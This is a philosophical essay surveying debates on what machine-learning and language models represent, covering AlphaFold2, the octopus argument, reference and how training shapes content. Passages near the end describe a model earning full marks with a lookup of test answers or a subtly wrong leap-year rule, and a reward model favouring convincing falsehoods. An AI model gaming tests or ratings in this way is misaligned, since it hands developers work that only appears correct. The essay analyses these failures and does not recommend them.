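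Frisch doesn't allow what he calls a vertical extension. He gives the example of a quantum-mechanical model of the waves in a body of water, which would have something like 10<sup>25</sup> variables. The model's equation may well have a solution, but nobody has it or could use it, and no existing practice settles how the variables would map onto the water. Frisch concludes that quantum mechanics doesn't represent the waves, and that the idea that fundamental physics represents everything is a myth. He suspects that van Fraassen would be reluctant to go this far.

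Many physicists would also be reluctant, and might reply that their practice with small quantum systems already settles how to treat large ones. Frisch answers that this reply assumes nature has a preferred division into parts and relations, independent of anyone's modelling. He and van Fraassen both decline to make that assumption, but a reader who finds it reasonable has little reason to accept Frisch's conclusion about water.

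Frisch repeats van Fraassen's reply to the loss of reality objection. From this reply, Frisch concludes that people can judge whether someone else's description of a phenomenon is adequate only by comparing it with the phenomenon as they themselves represent it.

### Who takes the training data to represent the world

Van Fraassen's reply concerns scientists, and neither he nor his critics apply it to AI in the works discussed here. For it to apply to AI, someone would have to take the training data as a representation of the world and vouch for it. This could be the developer, the user or the AI system itself.

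The developer of the network that reads a weight's position off film fits the role well. She takes her labels to be the true positions, so unless she withdraws them, she can't say that the network matches the labels but perhaps not the weight. As with the graph of the deer, this applies only to the frames she labelled.

The developer of a language model is in a different position, because her corpus contains novels, jokes and sentences that contradict each other. She can vouch for it as a sample of what people write, but not for all of it as an account of the world. Van Fraassen's equivalence then holds with writing as the phenomenon. For her, asking whether the model fits the corpus is no different from asking whether it fits the writing she sampled, and neither question is about Poland. If she trained the model only on an encyclopaedia she trusted, she would be closer to the deer scientist.

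Applying Ghins's account to a corpus means looking for the judgements behind the data, most of which the writers made. Someone who wrote in good faith that Warsaw is the capital of Poland was attributing a property to a real city. But each writer vouched at most for their own sentences, at the time of writing, and none of them put the corpus forward as a description of anything. The deer scientist both relies on the counts and vouches for the graph. With a corpus, some people make the judgements and others assemble the data, and possibly nobody vouches for the whole.

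Most users never see the training data, so they can hardly take it as a representation of anything. Frisch quotes van Fraassen's own warning against slipping from "there exists" to "we have". Users do have the model's output. Someone who accepts "Warsaw" as the answer to a question about Poland's capital can't coherently add that Warsaw may not be the capital. For that user, accepting the answer connects the output with Poland without going through the training data. A linguist might instead take the same output as an example of how people write.

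The AI system itself is the hardest candidate to assess. Suppose an assistant answers "Warsaw" and adds that its training data may be out of date. This disclaimer is not a counterexample to van Fraassen's point that a scientist can't offer a representation and doubt it at the same time. The scientist could say much the same about a population graph that ends in 2025, without paradox, because she would be vouching for the population only up to that year. A person who sincerely gave the assistant's disclaimer would be treating the data as a record of the world that can go out of date, which is close to the attitude that van Fraassen's reply requires.

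It doesn't follow that the assistant has this attitude. A printed atlas can carry a note that borders may have changed since publication, but the publisher, not the atlas, takes the maps to represent the borders. The assistant may produce the disclaimer because its developers trained it to or because the phrase is common in text about chatbots.

An assistant that attaches the disclaimer to every answer, including the number of protons in a carbon atom, shows little sign of treating its data as a dated record. The disclaimer would be better evidence if the assistant attached it to prices and office-holders but not to protons, and changed its answer when a recent and reliable source named Kraków. Even this could be a trained habit, and the behaviour alone might not show whether any internal state represents Poland itself.

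If the assistant did take its data to represent the world, the equivalence would hold for the assistant but not for the people studying it. Researchers who know that the capital has moved can see that an answer fits the old texts but not the country. They are comparing someone else's representation with the world as they themselves represent it, which Frisch allows. So van Fraassen's reply gives them no reason to treat the data and the world as the same target, even if the assistant cannot tell the two apart.

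The reply also assumes that someone can already think about the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Callender and Cohen's General Griceanism, the view that scientific representations derive their status from more fundamental representations, namely mental states. A graph can represent the deer because a person who has thoughts about deer uses it that way. People whose thoughts are already connected to Poland could likewise give training data or a trained model that connection. An AI system could do this for its own data only if it already had states about Poland, and the reply was supposed to help settle whether it does.

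## What machine-learning models represent for the people who use them

Van Fraassen's deer scientist calculates next year's population with her model and concludes that the herd will be about that size. Philosophers call this surrogative inference (drawing conclusions about a target by reasoning with a model of it). People also draw conclusions from trained networks. One can discuss what they are entitled to conclude, and about what, without first deciding whether a network's internal states function as representations within the system.

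Networks used in science are easier to start with than chatbots, because scientists usually say what they want a network to tell them about.

### Networks whose parts have no agreed meaning

In the formula for Atwood's machine, each symbol stands for a physical quantity, so anyone can change one of the masses and see how the acceleration changes. A simple statistical model allows the same kind of reasoning. If it predicts a field's yield from rainfall and fertiliser, one of its numbers may be the amount that an extra centimetre of rain adds to the yield when the fertiliser stays the same.

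A deep network is harder to interpret. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) notes that from one vantage point it is only a function with adjustable parameters, which an algorithm fits to data, and asks what could make it special as a scientific tool. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval reports that Boge had earlier doubted that the inside of a network contains the concepts needed to reason from its parts to parts of the world. A single unit often responds to an odd mixture of features, and a single weight may mean nothing.

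Duede starts from a network's first and last layers. Suppose researchers train a network to predict basketball players' points per game from their heights and weights. The numbers in the first layer match a table of the players' measurements, and the researchers read the last layer as points per game. Duede thinks this is enough to show that the network represents the players. How finely it represents them depends on how many of its parts stand for something about the players.

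Duede compares networks with the lattice gas, a model physicists have used for fluids. Time in the model moves in steps, and everything happens at the points of a flat grid. The model gets the large-scale flow of a fluid about right, but anyone who read the grid as a description of water would draw false conclusions about what water is made of. Similarly, researchers may trust a network's outputs about players without supposing that a hidden unit represents stamina.

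One of Duede's own examples raises a problem for this view. A photograph of a painting of an orchard carries a lot of information about the orchard, but Duede says it represents the painting. The table of measurements relates to the players roughly as the painting relates to the orchard, so a network trained on the table might represent only the table. Duede can reply that the researchers take the numbers to denote the players. That seems right, and someone could likewise use the photograph to find out how the orchard looked. But the reply means that the network is connected to the players by how the researchers interpret its inputs and outputs, which doesn't require anything inside the network to make that connection.

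### Link uncertainty and toy models

Researchers can intend a network to be about something and still be wrong to trust it. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, says the main difficulty is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. She thinks this usually matters more than not knowing how the model works. A traveller doesn't need to know how a program drew a map of the New York subway, as long as the map shows the right connections between stations.

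One of her examples is a network that medical researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was very accurate, and it classified patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. A doctor who used the network to decide who could do without treatment would have put those patients in danger. The network's output was correct about their risk under existing care but wrong about their risk without it, which was what the doctor needed to know.

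Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggest that machine-learning models help people understand the relationships between features as the data represent them, which would make the data the target. Sullivan replies that this is sometimes true, but that scientists generally use those relationships to learn about something else. Her answer is a more convincing description of what scientists want. The pneumonia researchers wanted to know about patients, although the relationship their network found was a reliable guide only to patients treated the same way as those in the records.

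Sullivan's best-known case is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Its developers shrank the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, and the network receives them as arrays of red, green and blue values. Tamir and Shech worry that this processing makes the data less like skin. Sullivan answers that a representation needn't resemble its target if people know how to translate it. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one, but a viewer who knows to invert the colours can draw the same conclusions about him from it.

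She compares such networks with toy models, which are simple and highly idealised. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses a checkerboard with two kinds of counter. A counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated even when this preference is weak. No real city works like the board, where moving costs nothing and institutional racism doesn't exist. So users conclude only that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation, not that every city will become segregated.

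Researchers must similarly translate the skin-lesion network's behavior into a claim about melanoma. They first find out which features of a photograph, perhaps uneven pigment, led the network to classify a mole as melanoma. They then infer that uneven pigment may indicate melanoma in patients. This remains a hypothesis until other evidence connects uneven pigment to the disease.

The first step is less reliable than it sounds, because some popular techniques for highlighting the important parts of an image fail basic tests of whether their results depend on what the network has learned. People who use Schelling's model don't have this problem, because he wrote the rules for the counters.

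### Whether the design of a network matters

Kieval thinks the comparison with toy models obscures an important difference in how people use them. People who use Schelling's board know from the start that counters stand for residents and squares for homes, and they reason with these parts. People who use a network usually just enter the input and read off the output. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, in which the user gets a result from the model and concludes that something is true of the target. Probes and interventions can show how a network arrives at its results, but in his view this doesn't by itself give people a model they can use to reason about the world.

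Many philosophers hold that a model represents its target because of some relation between them, such as similarity or denotation, which users establish by interpreting the model's parts. Kieval argues that networks don't represent their targets on such views. Others, whom he calls deflationary, require only that people have a justified practice of drawing conclusions from the model. But even a recent deflationary account by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord requires users to interpret the model's elements in terms of the target. A looser account could drop this requirement, but it would make representation trivial, because an oracle that reliably answered yes or no would then represent everything people asked it about.

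Kieval's solution is to look at how engineers design a network before they train it. The developers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, designed parts of the network around the triangle inequality. If one amino acid in a protein is 4 units from a second, and the second is 5 units from a third, then the first and third can't be more than 9 units apart. No arrangement in space could match estimates that broke this rule. Kieval calls this kind of design indirect characterisation, because the developers use what they know about the target to restrict what the network can learn, without specifying what the network's individual units mean. He concludes that a network represents its target only if its designers have done something of this kind, which rules out off-the-shelf networks.

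Knowledge of this kind is a good reason to trust a network's predictions, but it is less clear that it helps determine what the network represents. The triangle inequality holds for stars and cities as well as for amino acids. The distances in AlphaFold2 are distances between amino acids because its developers trained it on records of proteins, and they could have trained a generic network on the same records. Kieval also describes the benefit of a suitable design as stronger warrant for users' conclusions, and warrant comes in degrees. It would be odd if two networks made the same predictions about the same proteins but only one represented them. It seems more accurate to say that users have better reason to rely on one of them.

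Kieval doesn't apply his test to language models, but it probably wouldn't support the claim that they represent Poland. Their designers have built in ways of relating each token to the tokens around it, which reflects some knowledge of how text works but none of how countries choose their capitals.

### AlphaFold and the no-miracles argument

AlphaFold2 is a good case for comparing these views because its users agree about what they want from it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein can do. AlphaFold2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, a competition that compares predicted shapes with ones found by experiment, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The next-best system had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

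Duede's reasoning applies easily, since the input and output both have clear meanings in terms of proteins. Link uncertainty is fairly low, because experiments have checked many of the predictions. The network also passes Kieval's test. A biologist can therefore use it to infer where a protein's atoms are, but not how the chain folds, because the output describes only the finished shape. All of this is compatible with Boge's doubt about the network's insides.

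Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, make a case for drawing conclusions about what goes on inside neural networks. Scientific realists have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. The paper adapts this argument to networks by replacing approximate truth with accurate representation.

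In its simplest form, the argument says that accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones seldom do, so a system that succeeds is probably accurate. This is a fallacy. If accurate systems are rare enough, most of the successful ones will still be inaccurate. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore use a version, due to Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that estimates how common accuracy is from the overall rate of success. Let *S* mean that a system is successful and *A* that it is accurate. Then

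P(*A*) = [P(*S*) − P(*S*|not *A*)] / [P(*S*|*A*) − P(*S*|not *A*)]

In an example that they give for scientific theories, 90% of accurate ones succeed, 10% of inaccurate ones succeed, and 30% succeed overall. So P(*A*) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is accurate is

P(*A*|*S*) = P(*S*|*A*) P(*A*) / P(*S*) = 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75

The result is very sensitive to how often inaccurate systems succeed. If they succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%, and the other figures stay the same, P(*A*) falls to about 0.08 and P(*A*|*S*) to about 0.23. There is reason to worry that inaccurate networks succeed often. The network that read the time from a clock in the corner of the film, and ignored the falling weight, would have passed any test on films of the same kind. AlphaFold2 is a stronger case, because no obvious clue of this sort would reveal the shape of a protein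 whose structure nobody had yet published. The overall rate of success is also hard to estimate, because developers tend to discard networks that fail.

Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that their argument is as good as the traditional one. They point out that an opponent of scientific realism could treat the conclusion about networks as a reason to reject both arguments.

They also disagree with Boge, who, they report, argued that talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor unless a human interprets them. They reply that a state can be about something without anybody intending it to be, as brain states presumably are. On this view, the network's states would represent proteins within the system, not only for biologists. But predictive success doesn't show what the states are about. They acknowledge that a model can look inaccurate because people have mistaken its target.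 For example, a simple pendulum model describes a real clock badly but accurately captures how changes in length and gravity affect the swing.

A follow-up, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), makes the weaker claim that success supports only the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about anything. The paper presents this version as more plausible and illustrates it with GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather. It probably is more plausible, but it drops the part of the argument about targets. A quasi-representation could help produce a good forecast without being about the weather or the weather records.

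### What fixes the target of a language model

Biologists agree that AlphaFold2 is for learning about proteins, but chatbot users don't agree on what chatbots are for. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* considers three things that might determine what a model represents: its content, its users' intentions, and norms for using it.

If a model's content determines what it represents, then it represents whatever it is relevantly similar to, provided that people use the similarity. For a language model, the natural candidate is the structure of a language. Some evidence supports this, since researchers have found parts of language models that track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. But a language model also contains much besides grammar. It can produce the statement that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, and its developers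 have trained it to be polite. Ruyant concludes that the model as a whole resembles only an assortment of rules, facts and habits.

Users' intentions might explain what a model represents better than actual resemblance does, because people can intend a model to resemble something it doesn't. Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay with real water in it. They didn't need to understand every detail of the flow to specify that the model should reproduce it accurately. Ruyant thinks users of a language model can't specify anything comparable about its billions of parameters.

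Users can interpret a machine-learning model's inputs and outputs. Given "Venus is a", a model may produce "planet", which could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. If users' intentions determine what it stands for, it stands for the object whenever a user takes it that way.

Ruyant objects that this makes misuse impossible. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, not using an inaccurate map of Brussels, because the map doesn't represent Brussels, whatever its user intends. Ruyant therefore prefers to let norms determine what a model represents. These norms may come from the model's makers, from institutions or from established practice. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by filtering the training data and rewarding some responses over others. He thinks that taking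 its outputs to be about Venus or Poland is the same kind of misuse.

### The argument from pieces of words

One of Ruyant's reasons for this conclusion concerns tokens. Some models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which are not meaningful parts of the word. One can represent a word by representing its parts, but the parts of a word aren't parts of the thing the word stands for. So, he argues, these tokens can't represent anything in the world directly. Calling them mistakes would be strange, since makers choose them on purpose and the model needs them to work. He infers that tokens denote words and pieces of words.

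The argument is sound for individual tokens but not for whole outputs. The "W" in "Warsaw" doesn't stand for any part of the city, yet a sentence in an encyclopaedia can be about Warsaw. The letters contribute by spelling the word, and "es" could contribute to an output in the same way. The requirement that every part of a vehicle stand for a part of its target suits many maps and photographs, but not writing.

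When discussing users' interpretations, Ruyant himself suggests that the vehicles are the text inputs and outputs. He could instead appeal to the bare network, which only assigns weights to possible next tokens. If those weights are the vehicle, their target is naturally what could come next in a text. But most users never see the weights. They read sentences, and the division into tokens is no reason to deny that those sentences are about Poland.

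He also points out that makers call these systems models of language, but this doesn't settle much, because makers also sell them as assistants that answer questions. His other argument is that a model trained on data about molecules represents molecules, so a model trained on texts should represent something linguistic.

Developers trained AlphaFold2 on records too, but biologists treat these as records of proteins because other biologists made and checked them for that purpose. The important difference is therefore whether people produced the records as evidence about something. Most text in a general corpus was not written as evidence, but doctors write case notes largely for that reason. If a hospital trained a language model on those notes to predict diagnoses, its staff would reasonably take the output to be about patients.

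### Appropriate texts and true ones

Ruyant's appeal to norms also raises the question of whose norms count. Everybody concerned with the Lisbon map agrees that it is for Lisbon. Some chatbot makers encourage people to ask about facts, and many people do. Ruyant says that these makers may be encouraging misuse, and that people converse with chatbots only playfully or as a means to an end. But if makers and established practice set the norms, it is hard to see how a use that both support can be misuse.

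He could answer that this would be a bad norm, because he thinks that language models are untrustworthy for this purpose and that norms of representation depend on how well a model performs. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the target depend partly on chatbots' reliability, which can vary between models.

Ruyant's positive account also connects a model's output to the world more than he suggests, because he lists factual constraints among those that define an appropriate text. Someone who asks for Poland's capital and reads "Warsaw" can infer that an appropriate answer would name Warsaw and, since appropriate answers to factual questions are usually true, that Warsaw is probably the capital. Ruyant allows that people can learn about the world indirectly in this way.

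The indirect route changes what counts as an error. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case. Ruyant says people shouldn't regard such inventions as a defect, because makers don't design these models to be accurate about the world. But if a maker's standard for legal answers rules out invented cases, the chatbot has misrepresented the class of appropriate texts, which is a defect by Ruyant's own account. If the maker's reviewers haven't heard about a move from Warsaw to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" represents the class correctly but misleads the user.

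According to Ruyant, people who talk to a chatbot take part in a fiction. The model helps them imagine how a conversation would go, and they supply any connection with the world themselves. He compares this with engineering. A letter drafted by a chatbot becomes real when a person sends it, just as a planned bridge is imaginary until somebody builds it. He would prefer medical chatbots to present a fictional human doctor instead of an "AI doctor", so that patients would notice the pretence.

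The comparison works well for letters, which are drafts until somebody adopts them, but less well for factual questions. A person who asks a chatbot for a train time and then goes to the station relies on the output much as they would rely on a printed timetable. Whether they imagined a conversation makes no difference to what they do.

### Language models as models of language

Ruyant denies that a chatbot's target is the structure of language, because the model contains so much else. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, see this as less of a problem because scientific models often have surplus structure, meaning parts that represent nothing in the target. Absolute rest in a Newtonian model can be treated as surplus. By the same reasoning, a linguist who studies English with a language model could disregard what it contains about Pluto.

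Ladyman and Nefdt argue that how well a language model fits depends on which target the researcher chooses. A model fits its training text very well because it predicts that text successfully, so Csaba Veres has proposed calling such systems "corpus models". Ladyman and Nefdt reply that a corpus is a sample of everything people write and say, and that some of its patterns also hold outside it. They add that developers use human feedback as well as the corpus, and let some models look things up online.

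Language models are only loose models of how people learn a language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that for some classes of languages, no number of example sentences guarantees that a learner will identify the right one. Some linguists took this as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar. Language models learn to write fluently from examples without strong built-in assumptions about grammar, so they are at least relevant to that argument. But they learn from far more text than any child hears. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and a child who heard ten million words a year would need well over 100,000 years to hear that much. Such a model can show that a way of learning is possible, but not that children learn that way.

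Language is the most disputed target. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky study competence, a speaker's internal grammar, rather than performance, which is what the speaker says. A speaker's grammar may allow a sentence with any number of "very"s in a row, although nobody will ever say one with a million. If competence is the target, a model of text is at best indirect evidence about it.

Ladyman and Nefdt note that many linguists reject this distinction, and propose a more abstract target called modal structure, which includes facts about what is possible or likely and what would happen if things were different. Kepler's model of the solar system captures some modal structure because it implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, even though it doesn't describe forces. A language model might likewise capture which sentences are possible in English without using the mechanism people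 use.

Moro and colleagues have objected that language models learn impossible languages, ones that no human community could have, as easily as real ones. Ladyman and Nefdt counter with an experiment by Kallini and colleagues, who altered English in various unnatural ways. A small version of GPT-2 had more difficulty learning the altered versions than learning rules like those of human languages. This is some evidence that the model is sensitive to what human languages are like, and not merely to any regularity in its data. But the experiment tested only the form of sentences, and a model could do equally well on it even if every sentence it had learned about, say, Poland were false.

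## Whether training and use can connect internal states to the world

People can take "Warsaw" in a chatbot's answer to be about a city because they already have thoughts about cities, so their reading doesn't show that any state inside the chatbot is about the city. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text can't learn how the text relates to anything outside it. Much of the later debate concerns their thought experiment about an octopus.

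### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each speaker will respond to the other. One day it breaks the cable and begins answering one islander in the other's place. Its replies make sense, although it has never seen anything on the islands. Then the islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will now fail, because it can't connect the messages with an object.

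For language models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A text-bound system receives and produces only linguistic forms, meaning words considered as shapes or signals.
2. Its training can therefore teach it only how forms go together.
3. How forms go together doesn't determine what they stand for.
4. To represent coconuts, a system needs some further connection with coconuts.
5. A text-bound system has no such connection, because it neither perceives coconuts nor acts on them.
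6. So its states can represent words and their patterns, but not coconuts.

Bender and Koller asked whether such a system can learn what words mean. Williams notes that their story raises a similar challenge for internal representations. Someone could accept that the octopus doesn't understand English and still ask whether one of its internal states stands for coconuts.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every unknown string of symbols leads only to more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) restate it for networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They separate reference, the connection between a state and what it is about, from other things that researchers call grounding, such as links to the senses and to movement.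 They think some language models can achieve reference but don't claim that those models understand anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), have no firm view about the octopus, but they suggest that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. This is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, which assumes that the octopus is brilliant but will still be baffled. But the octopus must already be able to represent catapults to form a hypothesis about them, so the suggestion doesn't explain how the connection with the world arises.

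### Words that have a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) deny that a model receives only forms. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student, Luke, texts the same sentence, which is all he has ever read about Peano. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though what he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel, who proved the result.

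Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from other people, whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Hilary Putnam made a similar point with a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anybody knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about the liquids around them, yet "water" referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers can also rely on living experts, which is why someone who can't tell a beech from an elm still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

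If a language model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" in this way, its word refers to Peano even if the model has no experience of him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that models belong, but they find the usual objections weak. One objection is that a member must draw ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but these rely on connections between words, which are what language models learn best.

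Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to the words a model produces and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. This limit matters because a photocopy of Luke's message also contains a false sentence about Peano, though nothing inside the photocopier is about Peano. A language model does more than copy, since it writes new sentences, but the history they describe is still the history of the word. An internal state that helps produce the word could represent either the word or the man, and we can't tell which without knowing what the state does.

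In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) suggests that different concepts may get their reference in different ways. A chain of speakers may be enough to fix the reference of a name like Peano's, while colour concepts depend more on how a model's internal states relate to one another.

### Information that arrives through text

Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's weights and activations. Goldstein and Levinstein use this chain to answer the claim that models limited to text have no causal connection with cats. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is 1. Others require only that the state make it more probable. A state can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A barometer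 carries information about a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible, false or fictional. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who are writing have a coconut in view, compared with 1 in 50 of those writing the word "coconut". People writing the word are then 20 times as likely as writers in general to have a coconut in view, but 98% of them still don't.

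This objection is stronger against the claim that text tracks which objects are present than against the claim that it tracks lasting facts. People who write that coconuts grow on palm trees are seldom looking at a coconut, but if coconuts grew underground, most of them would write something else. Falsehood and fiction are harder to deal with, because what people write in those cases doesn't follow the facts.

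Even if text carried perfect information about the world, it would be unclear which of the two a state represents. Suppose the facts affect the state only by way of text. Then, by a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(state; facts) ≤ I(state; text)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, text would always do at least as well as the facts. But the same inequality holds in Landau and Keren's example of seeing a dog by way of an image on the retina. The rule would imply that people see retinal images instead of dogs, so it is a bad rule, and its verdict on language models counts for little.

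Jerry Fodor proposed another way to decide which of its causes a concept is about. A painted mule may trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, and zebras would still trigger it if mules didn't. Fodor concluded that the concept is about zebras. His account handles fiction well, since people could hardly tell stories about coconuts if nobody ever used the word for real ones. Applied to a language model, though, it seems to imply that the model's internal state represents the word "coconut" rather than the fruit, because the model would still have learned to respond to the word if English speakers had used it for a kind of shellfish.

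An internal state may not be tied to any single word. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in which the same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Such features might still be tied to a pattern of use that all three languages share.

Dretske added a learning period to his account. In this version, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject acquired that state, so it can later occur in the wrong circumstances and be mistaken. If training is the learning period, a state that carried information about Poland's capital would become false if the capital moved. But the state also carried information about text during training, so adding a learning period doesn't settle whether it represents text or the world.

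### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Most theories of representation require more than information. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet them all. The last column of the table adds a question they don't ask about each condition.

| Condition | Some of their evidence | Could a state about text meet it too? |
|---|---|---|
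| The state carries information about the world | Probes can read places and dates off activations | Yes, because text contains the same information |
| It affects behaviour | Interventions on states for grammatical number change the output | Yes |
| It supports ordinary patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 applied words such as "mop" much as people do | Less easily, if the reasoning works in unfamiliar cases |
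| Its structure mirrors the world's | Similarities among states for colour words partly match those among colours | Yes, if text has that structure as well |
| A selection process produced it | Training keeps weights that reduce error | That depends on what training rewards |

Musker and Pavlick's research on mops used short stories. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later finds the object and presses it against a wet floor. How readily GPT-4 called such an object a mop depended more on its physical structure and on what the user did with it than on why somebody had made it. People's judgements follow the same pattern. Musker and Pavlick were cautious about concluding that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops, because they had tested only its answers.

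Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may be unable to say that B is A. They conclude that the evidence for representations of the world is strong overall. The evidence is strong that models have representations, but most of it doesn't show whether they represent the world or text. Selection is the condition most likely to distinguish between these.

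### What a state was selected to do

Millikan, Dretske and Nicholas Shea have developed the view that a state's content depends on its function, and that its history determines that function. Williams relies mainly on Shea's version. For example, a frog snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. This habit survived because they were usually flies, which nourish frogs. So a frog that catches a flying pellet has failed, even though the pellet is small and black.

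Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a habit: natural selection, the habit's contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. Williams treats training as learning from feedback. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. They don't think it matters that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm adjusts weights to reduce the error.

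Philosophers disagree about what such states represent even in animals. Karen Neander held that certain perceptual states in toads represent small, dark, moving things, because natural selection favoured toads whose perception responded to them. A follower of Neander might say that a language model's states represent the text they respond to. On Shea's approach, what the states represent depends on what made the model's responses successful during training, which differs at each stage.

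### Next-token prediction

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the corpus, whether or not the corpus is true. Williams concludes that a purely pre-trained model's task is to produce likely text.

A state inside the model could still have a job other than predicting words. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the heart's job is to pump blood, because that is how hearts have helped animals survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest something similar about language models. Representing some physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training might favour states that track physical facts.

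Training would favour such states only where text follows the facts, since it doesn't reward a model for correcting a mistake that all the textbooks share. Where writers disagree, a state for the facts could be useful as a starting point that the model adjusts for each writer, as Williams imagines. But the model could instead use separate statistics for each kind of writer. Pre-training can thus make a state represent something in the world, but only experiments can show whether it has done so in a particular model.

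### Human ratings

Mollo and Millière think models trained on human feedback are especially good candidates for reference. According to Williams, this stage might matter because people can rate an answer low for being false, so truth helps shape the model. Patrick Butlin, whose view Søgaard reports, argues that feedback also brings a chatbot into the social exchange through which people share concepts. A teacher similarly brings a pupil into this exchange by correcting their use of "beech".

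The comparison with frogs also suggests a problem for this view. A frog gets no food from a pellet, but a model gets the same rating for a convincing falsehood as for a truth. The score usually comes from a reward model, which may favour falsehoods that no rater ever saw. By the standard Shea applies to frogs, the successful outcome might be a high score rather than a true answer.

A sniffer dog shows why this conclusion may be too quick. Its handler rewards it for sitting beside suitcases that the handler believes contain explosives. These beliefs are mostly right, so even though the rewards depend on them, it would be odd to conclude that the dog has learned to find whatever handlers believe to be explosives.

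A dog trained to find explosives can smell them. Another dog might earn the same rewards by watching the handler's face, but its internal state would then be about the handler. A text-only model has no sense like smell that connects it to Poland. It can calculate that 17 × 24 is 408 even when a rater gets it wrong, but its answer about Poland's capital depends on what people have written and which answers raters have preferred. At this stage of training, the facts therefore have more influence on what counts as success when raters look up the answer than when they reward a confident tone.

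Søgaard has a different objection to tying reference to feedback. Suppose pre-training has already made a model so good that training on ratings changes none of its weights. If reference depends on this training, the model refers to things but an exact copy that skipped the training doesn't. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since people copy models all the time. Mollo and Millière's view is a little less strict than the objection suggests. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models could achieve reference in limited domains without human feedback.

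It isn't absurd that two identical models could differ in content because of their histories alone, since Luke's sentence and the ants' tracks look the same but differ in meaning. But a model's states are supposed to help explain what it does, and identical models do the same things. If content depends on history, it seems to explain how a model came to behave as it does but add little to an account of how the model works now.

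### Code that runs and proofs that verify

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can mark. Suppose a model has to write a function that identifies leap years, and the marking program runs it on 1900, 2023 and 2024. Code that crashes gets no marks, however much it looks like good code. Nobody's opinion affects the result once the tests are in place. Running the code is an event in a computer, so a small part of the world defines success.

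The test result is still a record, and it may not show what the developers wanted to know. A function that counts every year divisible by 4, except those ending in 00, passes all three tests but is wrong about 2000. A function that merely looks up the three answers also passes. Training rewards both as much as it would a correct function. Further tests would expose these errors but might miss others.

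Proof checkers leave less room for this kind of error. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker works properly, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still differ from what the mathematician meant, for example because she left out a condition, and then the model has proved something else.

Checked outcomes give good reason to think that some of a model's states are about programs or mathematical relations. They give very little reason to think that any of its states are about Poland, because a model could get perfect marks in coding and mathematics even if its states for capital cities represented only patterns in text.

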